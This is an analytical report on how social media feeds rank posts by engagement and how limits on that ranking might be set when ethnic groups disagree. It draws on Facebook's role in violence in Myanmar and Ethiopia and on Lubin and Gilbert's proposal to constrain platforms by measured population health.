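# Setting the objectives of social platforms when a multiethnic public disagrees about acceptable limits

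## What a feed optimises and what limits can be placed on it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user of a platform sees, such as the posts or videos in a feed on Facebook, X, TikTok, YouTube or LinkedIn. Far more items are available than anyone could look at, so the system needs a rule for ranking them, and people at the company choose that rule. On most large platforms, it favours the posts that users seem most likely to react to. Critics argue that such a rule can damage mental health, trust between groups or the safety of a minority, and they propose limits on what a platform may do to get reactions. But any limit reflects a view of what is harmful, and the ethnic, religious and political groups that make up the public may disagree about that. *Accountability Infrastructure* (Lubin and Gilbert, 2023), which proposes regulating platforms by their effects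 on population health, argues that no single group in a multiethnic society has a monopoly on defining the legitimate limits.

### How a feed ranks posts

LinkedIn, a professional network with 1.2 billion members, has a fairly typical feed system. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. When a member opens the feed, the system gathers candidate posts from the member's own network and from strangers. A model trained on what members saw and did in the past then estimates, for each of several hundred candidates, the probabilities that this member will linger on the post beyond a set time, like it, comment on it or share it. The system combines these probabilities into one score, using a weight for each action, and sorts the candidates by score. A few business rules then adjust the order. The ranking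 has to finish within a few hundred milliseconds.

Engagement means users' measurable reactions to what a feed shows them, and a recommender system's objective is the quantity its engineers build it to increase. LinkedIn's engineers judged their new ranking model by engagement. They randomly assigned members to the old ranking or the new one, and reported that the new one raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%.

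X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its formula for scoring posts than most companies. According to its code documentation (X, 2026), it multiplies the predicted probability of each action a user might take by that action's weight, then adds the results. In August 2026 the company released the weights too. Social Media Today lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. Unwelcome reactions have negative weights: −31 for a block, −43 for "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report.

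*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the released code, explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability that one particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. Some readers therefore made a mistake when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that, without a very large weight, their predicted probability would hardly move the score.

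Changing a single weight can reverse the order of two posts. In an invented example, the model predicts that a viewer has a 20% chance of liking a holiday photograph, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. For an insult aimed at a rival group, the chances are 4%, 6% and 0.05%. Counting only those three actions, X's weights give the photograph a score of about 0.13 and the insult about 0.20, so the insult ranks higher. If the reply weight were lowered from 5 to 2 and the predictions stayed the same, the photograph would rank higher, by about 0.10 to 0.02.

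Something like this seems to have happened on the real platform. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a study of 715 American users, whose feeds Ziv Epstein and colleagues collected in late 2024. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but appeared to have a disproportionate influence on what the system showed next, and people often replied to posts that clashed with their own stated values. The study was observational, so it cannot establish how much of the pattern the ranking caused. But X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that people who replied angrily to posts had been shown more posts like them. In July 2026 the company raised the reply weight for posts by friends, which he said cut such "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. Platforms often adjust their weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's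 *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* noted of an earlier release.

An audit of the older Twitter feed gives firmer evidence that the objective matters. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found that, compared with a chronological feed, engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side, which users said made them feel worse.

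### Maximising engagement subject to limits

A platform can respond by changing the objective, or it can keep the objective and put bounds on the results. A constraint, or limit, is a bound on some measured outcome that the system must respect while it pursues its objective. In symbols, the task becomes:

> maximise E(π) subject to Hₖ(π) ≤ cₖ, for every k from 1 to K

Here π is the ranking policy, the rule that turns candidate posts into ordered lists, and E(π) is the engagement the platform can expect under that policy. For each of the K limits, Hₖ(π) is the level of one outcome in one population under the policy, such as the share of hostile posts among everything teenagers see, and cₖ is the highest level allowed. The system's specification consists of its objective, constraints, inputs and measures.

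An aggregate limit, such as a cap on the share of hostile material across millions of feeds, differs from content moderation, which judges posts one at a time and removes those that break a rule. No single post can breach the cap, so engineers have to enforce it through the score each post receives. They can, for instance, subtract points for predicted hostility and raise the penalty until the share falls to the cap.

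*ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure of this general kind that YouTube uses. It has a primary metric and a set of secondary metrics, each with a minimum level called a "guardrail". A minimum for a good outcome works the same way as a maximum for a bad one. Each secondary metric has a weight in the ranking formula. On a small fraction of requests, the system shows random pairs of videos. It works out which video in each pair a given set of weights would have ranked higher, and uses users' reactions to estimate the level each metric would reach under those weights. It then picks the smallest weights that meet all the guardrails, and repeats the process on a regular schedule, such as daily. If the ordinary ranking already meets a guardrail, the weight for that metric is zero.

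The engineers tested this on a version of the ranking that they had altered so that one guarded metric would fall. The metric dropped by 13.4% with a weight fixed by hand and by 2.25% with the automatic weights. So a limit that is defined as absolute may hold only approximately in a live system. More importantly, the procedure finds the weights but not the levels εᵢ, which somebody at the company has to set. The paper describes the metric in that test only as "a video property".

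Mathematically, a limit need not protect the public, and in published examples it has often protected the business. *Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations* (2016) maximises clicks on a feed while keeping revenue above a set level. *PASTO* (2021) maximises watch time while allowing likes and shares to fall by no more than about 2%. Platforms therefore already know how to give up some of one quantity to protect another. A social limit adds the difficulty of saying what to protect, for whom and how strictly.

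### Outcome, population and threshold

Setting any limit requires choosing which outcome to measure, in which population, and where to put the threshold. To illustrate, consider a hypothetical platform where group A makes up 80% of users and group B 20%, and members of both groups see the same number of posts. Engineers have prepared three ranking policies and know how each would perform. The outcome is exposure to hostile posts, measured as a share of all the posts a group sees.

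| | Engagement | Exposure in group A | Exposure in group B | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 100 | 2% | 9% | 3.4% |
| Policy 2 | 94 | 2% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Policy 3 | 88 | 1% | 2% | 1.2% |

Suppose the platform caps exposure at 5% on the overall average. All three policies comply, so the platform picks Policy 1, which has the highest engagement. If the 5% cap applies to each group separately, Policy 1 fails because group B's exposure is 9%, and the platform picks Policy 2. If the cap is 3% for each group, only Policy 3 complies. The cap alone changes the platform's choice, since the objective and the policies are the same in all three cases.

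The smaller a minority is, the less a limit on the average protects it. While group A stays at 2%, exposure in group B could climb to 17% before the overall average reached 5%. If group B were 5% of users, it could climb to 62%. Lubin and Gilbert want measurements for subgroups for this reason. Effects do differ between groups. In Epstein's sample, the pull towards posts that clashed with users' values was stronger among Democrats, for reasons he could not identify. The technique for treating groups separately has existed for years. *Optimal Convergence for Stochastic Optimization with Multiple Expectation Constraints* (2019) chooses the spacing of advertisements cohort by cohort to raise revenue, though its guardrails still apply to the total.

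The outcome is harder to measure than the table suggests, because software has to count "hostile" posts and may do so more accurately for some groups than for others. Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021), a summary of reporting by the Washington Post, describes this problem at Facebook. The company's detection software caught comments denigrating white people more aggressively than attacks on any other group. Its researchers proposed retuning the software towards posts against Black, Jewish, LGBTQ, Muslim and mixed-race people, which their survey had identified as the worst. Executives rejected the plan and kept to a "politically neutral" stance, although a spokesman said that the company had adopted parts of it. On the invented platform, a detector that missed half of the hostile posts shown to group B would record 4.5% instead of 9%, so Policy 1 would pass a 5% cap for each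 group without any change to the cap.

People can also agree on the outcome and the population without agreeing on a numerical limit. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes a panel on local journalism that examined the top five stories in news feeds for different places. In the feed for Des Moines, four outlets supplied 85 of the 100 articles. In its report, the panel called for more variety but did not say how many outlets would be enough. Choosing between Policy 2 and Policy 3 requires a similar judgement, which arithmetic cannot settle, about whether to give up six points of engagement to reduce exposure from 5% to 2% in group B and from 2% to 1% in group A.

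### Disagreement, correctness and legitimacy

People arguing over such a bargain tend to conflate three questions: whether people disagree about it, whether it has a correct answer, and who has the right to decide.

Surveys and interviews can show whether people disagree. Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioners Versus Users*, interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners of recommender systems on Chinese platforms for restaurants, travel and other local services. Both groups cared about fairness but had different ideas of what it meant. The sample is small and the subject is shopping, so the study provides little evidence about ethnic conflict. Still, it suggests that people may all endorse a limit such as "treat groups fairly" but disagree about what it means, and that this may become clear only when someone has to implement it.

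A question can have a correct answer even when people disagree about it, as they once did about whether smoking causes lung cancer. Some disagreements about feeds are of this kind, such as how much hostile material it takes before members of a minority stop speaking in public, but others may not be. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out that free expression conflicts with safety, because a platform where anyone may say anything will leave some users feeling threatened. Value pluralism is the view that there are several genuine values and no common scale for ranking them. On this view, better data might never settle how much free expression to give up for safety, or the reverse.

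Legitimacy is the right to set a rule for people who disagree with it, whether or not the rule is correct. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs and still have no right to perform it without consent. Similarly, if research proved that exposure above 3% does lasting harm to group B, that would be a strong argument for Policy 3, but it would not by itself give the researchers or the company the right to impose it on everyone else. Those who have the right to set a rule can also get it wrong, as when a parliament sets a speed limit too high. Likewise, a fair vote in which group A chose Policy 1 would still leave group B's exposure at 9%, though some would deny that a majority has the right to make that choice at all.

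### Choosing in advance, and choosing nothing

Setting a limit in advance can mean setting it before the system goes into use or before anyone knows the system's effects, and these moments can be years apart. In 2023 researchers randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinion in a conservative direction. By the time they published, X had rebuilt its ranking around a model derived from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI, so their findings apply to a system that no longer runs. Short experiments before a full launch will detect a fall in likes, but they are poorly suited to detecting slow changes in how groups regard one another, so whoever picks the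 first threshold for those changes is partly guessing.

A platform that waits until the effects are clear before setting a limit is still choosing a policy, because leaving a limit out of the formula is the same as setting cₖ so high that it never binds. With no cap, the invented platform runs Policy 1, and group B sees 9%. Uncapped ranking also favours some values over others. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) labelled the values expressed in users' existing feeds and found that engagement ranking favoured individualistic ones. There can be good reasons to leave a limit out, such as a measure too crude to trust or a fear of giving the company more power over speech, but they need defending to group B like the reasons for any other policy.

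Four questions can therefore be put to any arrangement for limiting a feed, including an arrangement with no limits.

1. **Who sets the limit?** The party that picks the threshold may differ from the one that defines the outcome or runs the measurement.
2. **What do they fix in advance?** Some choices have to precede the evidence. A platform may fix a number, or only a procedure for arriving at one.
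3. **How can anyone revise it?** YouTube's software can recompute its weights every day, but a threshold changes only when someone with the authority to change it learns that it was wrong.
4. **What can a minority do if it loses the vote or suffers the harm?** Group B might have an appeal, a veto, a separate measurement or a different feed, or it might have nothing except the option to leave.

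## Facebook in Myanmar and Ethiopia: one company's objective in divided societies

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the mostly Buddhist country. They drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. For years beforehand, soldiers, nationalist monks and ordinary users had posted hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook. The company, since renamed Meta, had no staff in the country and very few anywhere who could read Burmese. When civil war broke out in Ethiopia in 2020, critics made similar complaints about Facebook there. Many of these critics blame the company for optimising for engagement. Whether they are right depends on a question that Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) raise in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*: does instability come from the mere presence of harmful content on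 a platform, or from the company's decision to optimise a socially undesirable metric?

### Myanmar before August 2017

Internet use in Myanmar rose from 0.23% of the population in 2011 to 26% in 2017, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), the most detailed account of Facebook's part in the violence. Facebook had about 10 million users there by 2016 and 20 million by 2018. Phones came with the app installed, and shopkeepers often set up the customer's account. From July 2016, Facebook and a state telecoms agency offered a basic version of Facebook that used no paid data. Many people had no other source of online news, and the government made official announcements on the platform.

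The company's ability to read what these users wrote grew much more slowly. In mid-2014 its staff admitted to local activists that one Burmese-speaking moderator, based in Dublin, covered the country. Meta has never disclosed the number for 2017. The journalists Cecilia Kang and Sheera Frenkel, whom Amnesty International cites, counted five Burmese speakers for 18 million users in April 2018. However, the company told American legislators that June that it had added "dozens" over two years.

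Activists began warning Facebook in 2012. In July 2014 a false post accusing two Muslim men of raping a Buddhist woman set off deadly riots in Mandalay. Activists had tried to alert Facebook through a private group and got no reply. When the authorities blocked the platform on the third day, the researcher Matt Schissler asked his contact at the company about the block and got an immediate answer. In March 2015 he spoke at Facebook's headquarters, where an employee asked him whether the platform could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and he said it could. Two months later David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, told staff at the headquarters that Facebook might play the role that radio had played in Rwanda's genocide. He repeated the warning in January 2017.

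Facebook may have made things worse when, after the riots, it released a pack of "flower speech" stickers for users to put on hateful posts, with messages such as "Think before you share". According to Schissler, the ranking software counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and showed it to more people. Amnesty took his account from Kang and Frenkel's book, and no one has published the data that would confirm it. The account fits how engagement ranking works, since the software records that a user reacted but may not detect the reason.

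### Three inquiries, and what they concluded about ranking

A company can fail to remove hateful posts, and it can also promote them by placing them high in people's feeds. Three inquiries examined Facebook's role in Myanmar, and only the last looked closely at promotion.

The first was a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council. In March 2018 its chair, Marzuki Darusman, spoke of social media's "determining role" in the conflict, as Time reported. The final report that September used a milder word, "significant", but found the link between hate speech and real-world acts of discrimination and violence to be "more than circumstantial". The mission itself reported a post to Facebook four times. The post called a human rights defender a traitor, and users were demanding his death under it, but each time the company answered that it broke no rule. None of these findings concerned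 how Facebook ranked posts, and Chris Sidoti, one of the mission's three members, told Amnesty International that they had no information about how the algorithms worked. The mission recommended an independent investigation into how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

Facebook commissioned the second inquiry, BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), but the consultancy kept editorial control. The assessment drew on two visits and conversations with about 60 people, most of whom thought the platform's rules adequate and its enforcement poor. BSR applied the UN's principles on business and human rights, which distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it, and only being linked to it through a product. A company that contributes to a harm owes the victims a remedy, but one that is only linked to it does not. BSR put Facebook in the last category for hate speech and incitement,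 reasoning that users did the harm by breaking its rules, and added that its link to abuses in Myanmar "should not be overestimated". That classification assumes that the feed is passive. BSR mentioned that an algorithm ranks the feed, but on this point only advised the company to research how hate speech spreads. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a post on an international law blog, criticized the assessment for sidestepping the difficult questions the UN mission had raised.

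Amnesty concluded the opposite, that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the abuses because its algorithms actively promoted incitement. Amnesty had internal documents that the earlier inquiries lacked, which the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. One of them describes a 2020 staff investigation of a video by Wirathu, an anti-Rohingya monk whom Facebook had banned two years earlier. Staff found that over 70% of the video's views came from "chaining", in which the software automatically plays another video when one ends. Amnesty also cited internal research from 2016, which the Wall Street Journal had reported before Haugen's disclosures. It found that the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all the times people joined extremist groups.

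The 2016 research was reported in connection with political groups in Germany, the Wirathu finding came three years after the massacres, and most of the other documents date from 2019 and 2020. For Myanmar in 2017, Amnesty International relies mainly on witnesses, such as an aid worker who remembered that the vilest comments appeared first. None of the three inquiries compared what people in Myanmar saw that year with what an unranked feed would have shown them. Ranking probably spread hatred of the Rohingya further than it would otherwise have gone, but how much further is unknown.

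When Amnesty asked what Meta had done before 2017 to stop its algorithms amplifying hatred, the company replied that its investments since then had been "significant" and that litigation prevented it from discussing the earlier period. Warofka (2018), in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, had already admitted on the company's behalf that it had not been "doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite violence. This admitted a failure of moderation but did not address the platform's objective.

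### The change to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, about five months after the violence began, Facebook changed the objective of its feed. It said it wanted people to spend less time passively watching and more time interacting with friends and family, and it called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The change came too late to explain the massacres of 2017, though accounts of Facebook and ethnic violence sometimes link the two.

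The Wall Street Journal published the weights in September 2021, from Haugen's documents. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment or reshare earned thirty. Four significant comments therefore counted for more than a hundred likes, even if they were abuse aimed at a minority. Multipliers raised or lowered the score according to how close the people interacting were.

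According to the Journal, the company's researchers soon found misinformation, toxicity and violent content to be "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts, and political parties in Europe told the company that the change had led them to use more negative messages. In a December 2019 memo quoted by Amnesty International, an employee wrote that misinformation and hate had fallen by the company's measures in experiments where the ranking no longer predicted what users would pass on. The same employee asked what happens when a company brings virality to places where people already believe the worst about vulnerable ethnic groups, and answered, "we don't know".

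In April 2020 staff proposed to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that the feed stop boosting posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. According to the Journal's account of a colleague's notes, he was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced MSI, the company's measure of engagement.

Facebook did adopt other changes. The Washington Post reported that it gradually cut the weight of the angry reaction from five times that of a like in 2017 to zero in September 2020, after its data scientists had tied angry reactions to misinformation and toxicity. Users then saw less of both, and their activity on the platform did not fall. That change was global, but others applied only in certain countries. In June 2019 Facebook announced that it was reducing the reach of people in Myanmar who repeatedly broke its rules, and testing a limit on message forwarding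 in Sri Lanka. In 2021 it tested showing less political content in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United States, and later in Costa Rica, Sweden, Spain and Ireland. Some of these tests gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Facebook did not name Myanmar or Ethiopia among the countries in these tests.

Meta told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that a change in ranking had not caused them. That may well be true of the United States, but it does not address the company's own experiments, which concerned what the ranking added.

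### Ethiopia and the case in Nairobi

Facebook was using the MSI formula when war began in November 2020 between Ethiopia's federal government and the party that ruled Tigray, a northern region. Eritrean troops and militias from the neighbouring Amhara region fought on the government's side. Estimates of deaths by the November 2022 peace agreement run into the hundreds of thousands.

CNN reported in October 2021, again from Haugen's documents, that an internal Facebook team had warned in March that armed groups were using the platform to incite violence against ethnic minorities and that the company's countermeasures were inadequate. Haugen told the US Senate that engagement-based ranking was "literally fanning ethnic violence" in Ethiopia, and said that the company's safety systems covered only two of the country's six main languages. Her two complaints call for different remedies, since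 a company can hire speakers of Oromo or Tigrinya without changing its objective.

The best-known case is the murder of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at a university in the Amhara region. In October 2021 Facebook users posted his name and photograph and falsely accused him of helping Tigrayan forces. His son, Abrham Meareg, reported the posts. Gunmen killed the professor outside his home on 3 November, and at least one of the posts was still online more than a year later.

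In December 2022 the son sued Meta. He filed the case in the High Court of Kenya because the moderators responsible for much of the region worked in Nairobi. Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian researcher at Amnesty, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, joined him. They asked for a restitution fund of about 200 billion Kenyan shillings (roughly $1.6 billion at the time), more moderators, changes to stop the algorithm promoting incitement, and emergency measures like those Facebook used in the United States after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Meta replied that incitement breaks its rules, that it employs people with local knowledge and that it was improving its detection in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. It also argued that a Kenyan court had no authority over an American company. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it had jurisdiction, which allowed the case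 to proceed. It did not rule on the merits, including whether ranking contributed to the professor's death.

The case is weaker evidence about Facebook's objective than its fame suggests. The clearest failure was that Facebook left the posts up after the victim's son had reported them, and a chronological feed would not have prevented that. Fewer than one in ten Ethiopians used Facebook, and Tigray had no internet connection for much of the war. Soldiers committed many of the worst massacres there, and they had other motives and other ways to communicate. The blackout also kept many of the people with the most to report from using the reporting button.

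### Objective, neglect and propaganda

In Myanmar too, much of the harm would have happened under any objective, because the army ran a propaganda operation. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, the UN body that prepares case files for prosecutors, analysed 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017. The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reports the Mechanism's conclusion that the army had secretly set up a network of pages to spread fear and hatred of the Rohingya in a "systematic and coordinated" way. The commander-in-chief's two official pages had 1.3 million and 2.7 million followers by the end of 2017, and a chronological feed would also have delivered his posts to those followers.

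Some of the incitement spread through Facebook's messaging service, where senders choose the recipients, rather than through the feed. In September 2017, chain messages told Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack them, and told Muslims the reverse. The messages reportedly led mobs to attack Muslim houses and a mosque in two towns. BSR also noted that most people in Myanmar shared posts by copying and pasting the text, so a system that counts reshares would have missed much of the spread.

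Neglect explains much of the rest. One Rohingya teacher told Amnesty International that he had reported posts more than 100 times since 2014 without result. In June 2017 a visiting Facebook employee assured activists that reports took six hours on average. The activists tested this and found that most of the posts Facebook reviewed had waited more than 48 hours. The company later hired more people and improved its software. BSR records 60 Myanmar language experts by August 2018, the month Facebook banned the commander-in-chief. Facebook (2018) reported acting on about 64,000 pieces of content there in the third quarter of that year. Even so, in March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements containing anti-Rohingya hate speech that the UN mission had already documented, and Facebook approved them all. Human Rights Myanmar's *a year of hate speech and Facebook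 moderation in Myanmar*, written a decade after the hate campaigns, still found such material on the platform.

The objective can fairly be blamed only for something narrower, and perhaps the best evidence for that from before the massacres concerns how Facebook paid publishers. In 2016 Facebook introduced Instant Articles in Myanmar, a programme that paid publishers according to the clicks and views they attracted. Victoire Rio, a researcher who worked with local groups, found that six of the ten websites in Myanmar with the most Facebook engagement were legitimate media in 2015, two were in 2017, and none were in 2018. Clickbait sites had replaced them, and many spread stories about Muslims hoarding weapons in mosques. Some of the owners were simply running a business and had learned which content made money. The before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but it shows how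 an engagement objective could change what people wrote as well as what the feed selected.

### Would a better specification have been enough?

If Facebook had capped the share of anti-Muslim hate speech in Burmese feeds in 2015, its engineers would have needed to count such posts to enforce the cap, but the company had hardly anyone who could teach software to recognise them. Over 90% of phones in the country used a non-standard encoding for Burmese text, which made the task harder. In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook's own systems found only 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar; users and others reported the rest. Facebook could probably have easily met a cap based on what its software detected, even as hate speech filled the feeds.

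A cruder limit, one that didn't require judging individual posts, might have worked. In an internal document from about July 2019, quoted by Amnesty International, an employee wrote that the company could usually tell when a ranking change was likely to increase hate speech, even with imprecise detectors. It lacked a way to demote the right posts without burying many harmless ones. A company in that position can still refuse any ranking change that increases the total amount of hate speech, or switch off reshare predictions for a whole country. Both measures reduce engagement, and the employee added that "policy concerns" often blocked such launches anyway.

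Even a good specification would have needed revising, because nobody drafting one in California was likely to foresee that putting peace stickers on posts would promote them. People in Myanmar noticed this, and they also knew which rumours were dangerous and that the reporting system was failing. They told the company so for five years, but it had no obligation to act. With the formula and headquarters' knowledge unchanged, giving local groups the right to have reshare predictions suspended might have done more than choosing a better number for the formula.

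The Rohingya had even less recourse. They could report posts and later sue, as refugees did in late 2021 for $150 billion. Other refugees asked Meta to fund a $1 million education project in the camps in Bangladesh, and the company refused.

### Demands with no claim to be accommodated

If no single group in a multiethnic society may define the limits for everyone, the Buddhist majority's view of the Rohingya might seem to have deserved some weight. Rio describes public opinion in 2017 as overwhelmingly supportive of the army's use of force. A vote on what Facebook should allow would very likely have gone against the Rohingya, even if the state, which denied them citizenship, had let them take part.

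But the case for accommodating disagreement depends on all the parties still being there to disagree later. Most disputes about a feed can be reopened if they are settled badly. A demand to kill or expel one of the parties is different, because granting it removes the people who would have objected, and no compromise on it is acceptable. Such a demand should not influence the specification, however many people make it. International human rights law similarly requires states to prohibit incitement, and the UN mission wanted platforms to base their moderation on that law.

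This rules out demands, not the people who make them. Rohingya militants attacked police and border posts in 2016 and 2017, and a Buddhist villager who feared them had a right to say so and to want protection, but not to have Facebook spread a call for his neighbours' deaths to strangers. In Ethiopia, where forces on every side committed atrocities, sorting users into legitimate and illegitimate camps by ethnicity would have been wrong as well as impractical.

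Whoever administers the exclusion can also abuse it. Facebook's rules in 2018 defined terrorist organisations as non-governmental, so they could cover an ethnic minority's armed group but never the national army, whatever either did. BSR advised the company to narrow the definition to leave out legitimate combatants. A government at war will be tempted to describe its opponents' speech as incitement, which is a reason to keep the excluded category small and have someone other than the combatants apply it.

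If a platform removes only a small category of posts, many that users object to will stay up. Sawyeddollah, a young Rohingya activist, reported a post claiming that his people's birth rate was so high that they would soon rule the country. Facebook told him that it broke no rule. The post called for no violence, and people who value free expression can reasonably disagree with him about whether Facebook should have deleted it. But a decision to leave the post up does not settle whether the feed should have promoted it. The employee who wrote the December 2019 memo thought Facebook would never remove everything harmful but could at least "stop magnifying harmful content by giving it unnatural distribution".

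## Lubin and Gilbert's proposal to limit optimisation by population health

In *Accountability Infrastructure*, Lubin and Gilbert propose that platforms measure their users' health as routinely as they measure clicks, and change the product when the health of a group of users declines. Lubin had run the White House's digital strategy office under President Obama, and Gilbert was a postdoctoral fellow at Cornell Tech. Like the Facebook employee who wanted the company to stop magnifying harmful posts, they think that deleting posts one at a time leaves much of the problem unsolved. They discuss multiethnic societies only briefly, but the rest of the proposal depends on that discussion, because somebody has to decide what counts as a decline in health.

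### Acute and structural harm

Acute harm is injury that one person or system does to another within a short time, such as by making a threat or sharing a stolen intimate photograph. A moderator can find the post responsible and remove it. Structural harm is damage to a population that builds up through exposure to a whole system rather than to one post. Lubin and Gilbert give worsening mental health, discrimination and falling belief in institutions as examples. A teenager who sees two hundred photographs of thinner people every evening may develop an eating disorder, even though a moderator might find that none of the photographs broke a rule.

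Ranking by engagement can reinforce this kind of harm. If feeling worse makes the teenager scroll for longer, the system records the extra time as a success and shows more of the same. Moderation happens before this loop and can't interrupt it. Lubin and Gilbert would still keep moderators for acute harm, and they concede that their method works poorly for violent extremists because they are unlikely to answer surveys.

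Tech Policy Press' *Platform Enabled Structural Harms* uses "structural" differently. It locates the harm in the whole social and institutional system around the victim, and asks what allowed disinformation about the Rohingya to lead to violence. On this view, a post does more damage to people whom the state has already stripped of citizenship, so counting exposure alone would miss much of the harm. Measuring outcomes separately for each group, as Lubin and Gilbert want, partly answers this objection, but it doesn't help if the cause is a citizenship law that no platform can change.

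### The public health model

The proposal borrows from the nineteenth-century fight against epidemics. In 1854 the physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump on Broad Street, without knowing what organism caused the disease. Many reformers still believed in miasma, the theory that bad air spreads illness. In 1858 the stench of the Thames led the city to commission Joseph Bazalgette to build sewers that carried waste away from the water supply. Germ theory did not firmly replace miasma until about 1900, so cities were preventing deaths for decades before scientists agreed on what caused the diseases.

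Lubin and Gilbert compare posts to water, websites to pumps, and the feedback between users and ranking to the risk of infection. They conclude that regulators first need a way to observe effects and a way to intervene on a whole population, and needn't wait for a complete theory of how feeds cause harm.

Lubin and Gilbert acknowledge that the Victorians also had a firm consensus on their goal, which platforms lack. Almost everyone wanted fewer people to die of cholera, and clerks could count the dead. According to the paper, officials often used miasma theory to justify doing nothing for districts they considered too dirty to deserve help. A mistaken idea of harm can therefore most hurt the people whom the authorities already look down on.

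### A breaker in the feedback loop

Besides clicks and comments, a platform gets back its feed's effects on society, through users' moods and their dealings with one another, but hardly anyone measures these effects directly. Lubin and Gilbert propose adding a feedback loop that acts as a "breaker". Evaluators would track a few health outcomes alongside engagement, and the company would have to change the product if any outcome crossed its bound. This is the constrained problem from the start of the report, with health in place of Hₖ. Like an electrical breaker, the loop would do nothing most of the time, and Lubin and Gilbert expect most products to pass easily.

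They set three requirements for a metric:

- **Actionable:** product teams can use it while they are still deciding what to launch, instead of learning about the damage in a later audit.
- **Critical:** it concerns a compelling public interest, such as the health of a defined population or the working of basic institutions.
- **Comparable:** it is simple and standard enough to set one feature or product against another.

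They would begin with mental health and social trust. For depression, they suggest existing questionnaires, the shortest of which has two questions. A five-question test called SCOFF screens for eating disorders. Surveys usually measure trust by asking whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful". A platform could also ask users to pick whichever of 25 photographs fits their mood or, with their consent, collect sleep data from their phones and fitness devices.

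### Adding health questions to product tests

Platforms already run A/B tests, in which some randomly chosen users get a new version of the product and the rest keep the old one. The proposal adds health questions to these tests at three levels. Evaluators would survey users when a company launches a large new feature. For a product team's frequent small changes, they would compare users who received the whole batch with a holdout group that received none of it. They would also compare users who received all the changes made across the company, typically over a quarter, with a holdout group that received none. If the users who received those company-wide changes had worse health, the company would go back to the last version that passed.

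Judging changes together leaves engineers some freedom, since they can keep a harmful feature if others offset the harm. The harmful feature is also harder to identify.

To get separate results for small groups, Lubin and Gilbert want evaluators to oversample people at risk, which means surveying more of them than their share of users would produce. They mention communities of colour, queer communities and religious minorities. A standard formula shows why this matters. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of people who say that most people can be trusted in the holdout group and among other users. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each side needs about n answers:

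> n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a fall in trust from 30% to 28%, evaluators need about 8,100 answers on each side of the comparison. If a minority makes up 2% of users, a random sample of that size includes only about 162 of its members, and trust among them would have to fall from 30% to about 17% for the test to detect it reliably. Detecting the smaller fall within the minority would require 8,100 of its members on each side, which is feasible if the platform has 200,000 minority users but impossible if it has 10,000. Statistical models can supplement small samples with information from similar users, but Lubin and Gilbert still expect many relevant groups to be too small to measure.

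Holdouts have two further weaknesses that tend to make a platform look safer than it is. First, they compare a product with its earlier version, so they miss any harm that both versions do. In Myanmar, a holdout begun in early 2017 would have compared two feeds that were both already full of hatred of the Rohingya. Second, users affect one another, so a change to some people's feeds can also harm people in the holdout group. A Muslim shopkeeper in that group would still have lived among neighbours whose feeds had changed. This second problem is probably worse for measuring trust than for measuring sleep, because trust depends heavily on how other people behave.

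### Duties that grow with size, and nine steps

The paper sketches a scale of duties so that small companies face little extra work:

| Monthly users | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Submit a plan for measuring possible structural harms |
| 10 million | Collect data on them consistently |
| 50 million | Pass enforceable quarterly assessments, with results for key subgroups |
| 100 million | Pass monthly assessments, plus separate ones for changes to any part of the product with at least 50 million users |

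A platform's obligations depend on whether a regulator counts users worldwide or by country. Under a national count, Facebook, with 20 million users in Myanmar, would have had to collect data there but not to pass any test. Lubin and Gilbert also accept a simpler threshold of 10% of the population, like the EU's, which would have covered Facebook in Myanmar.

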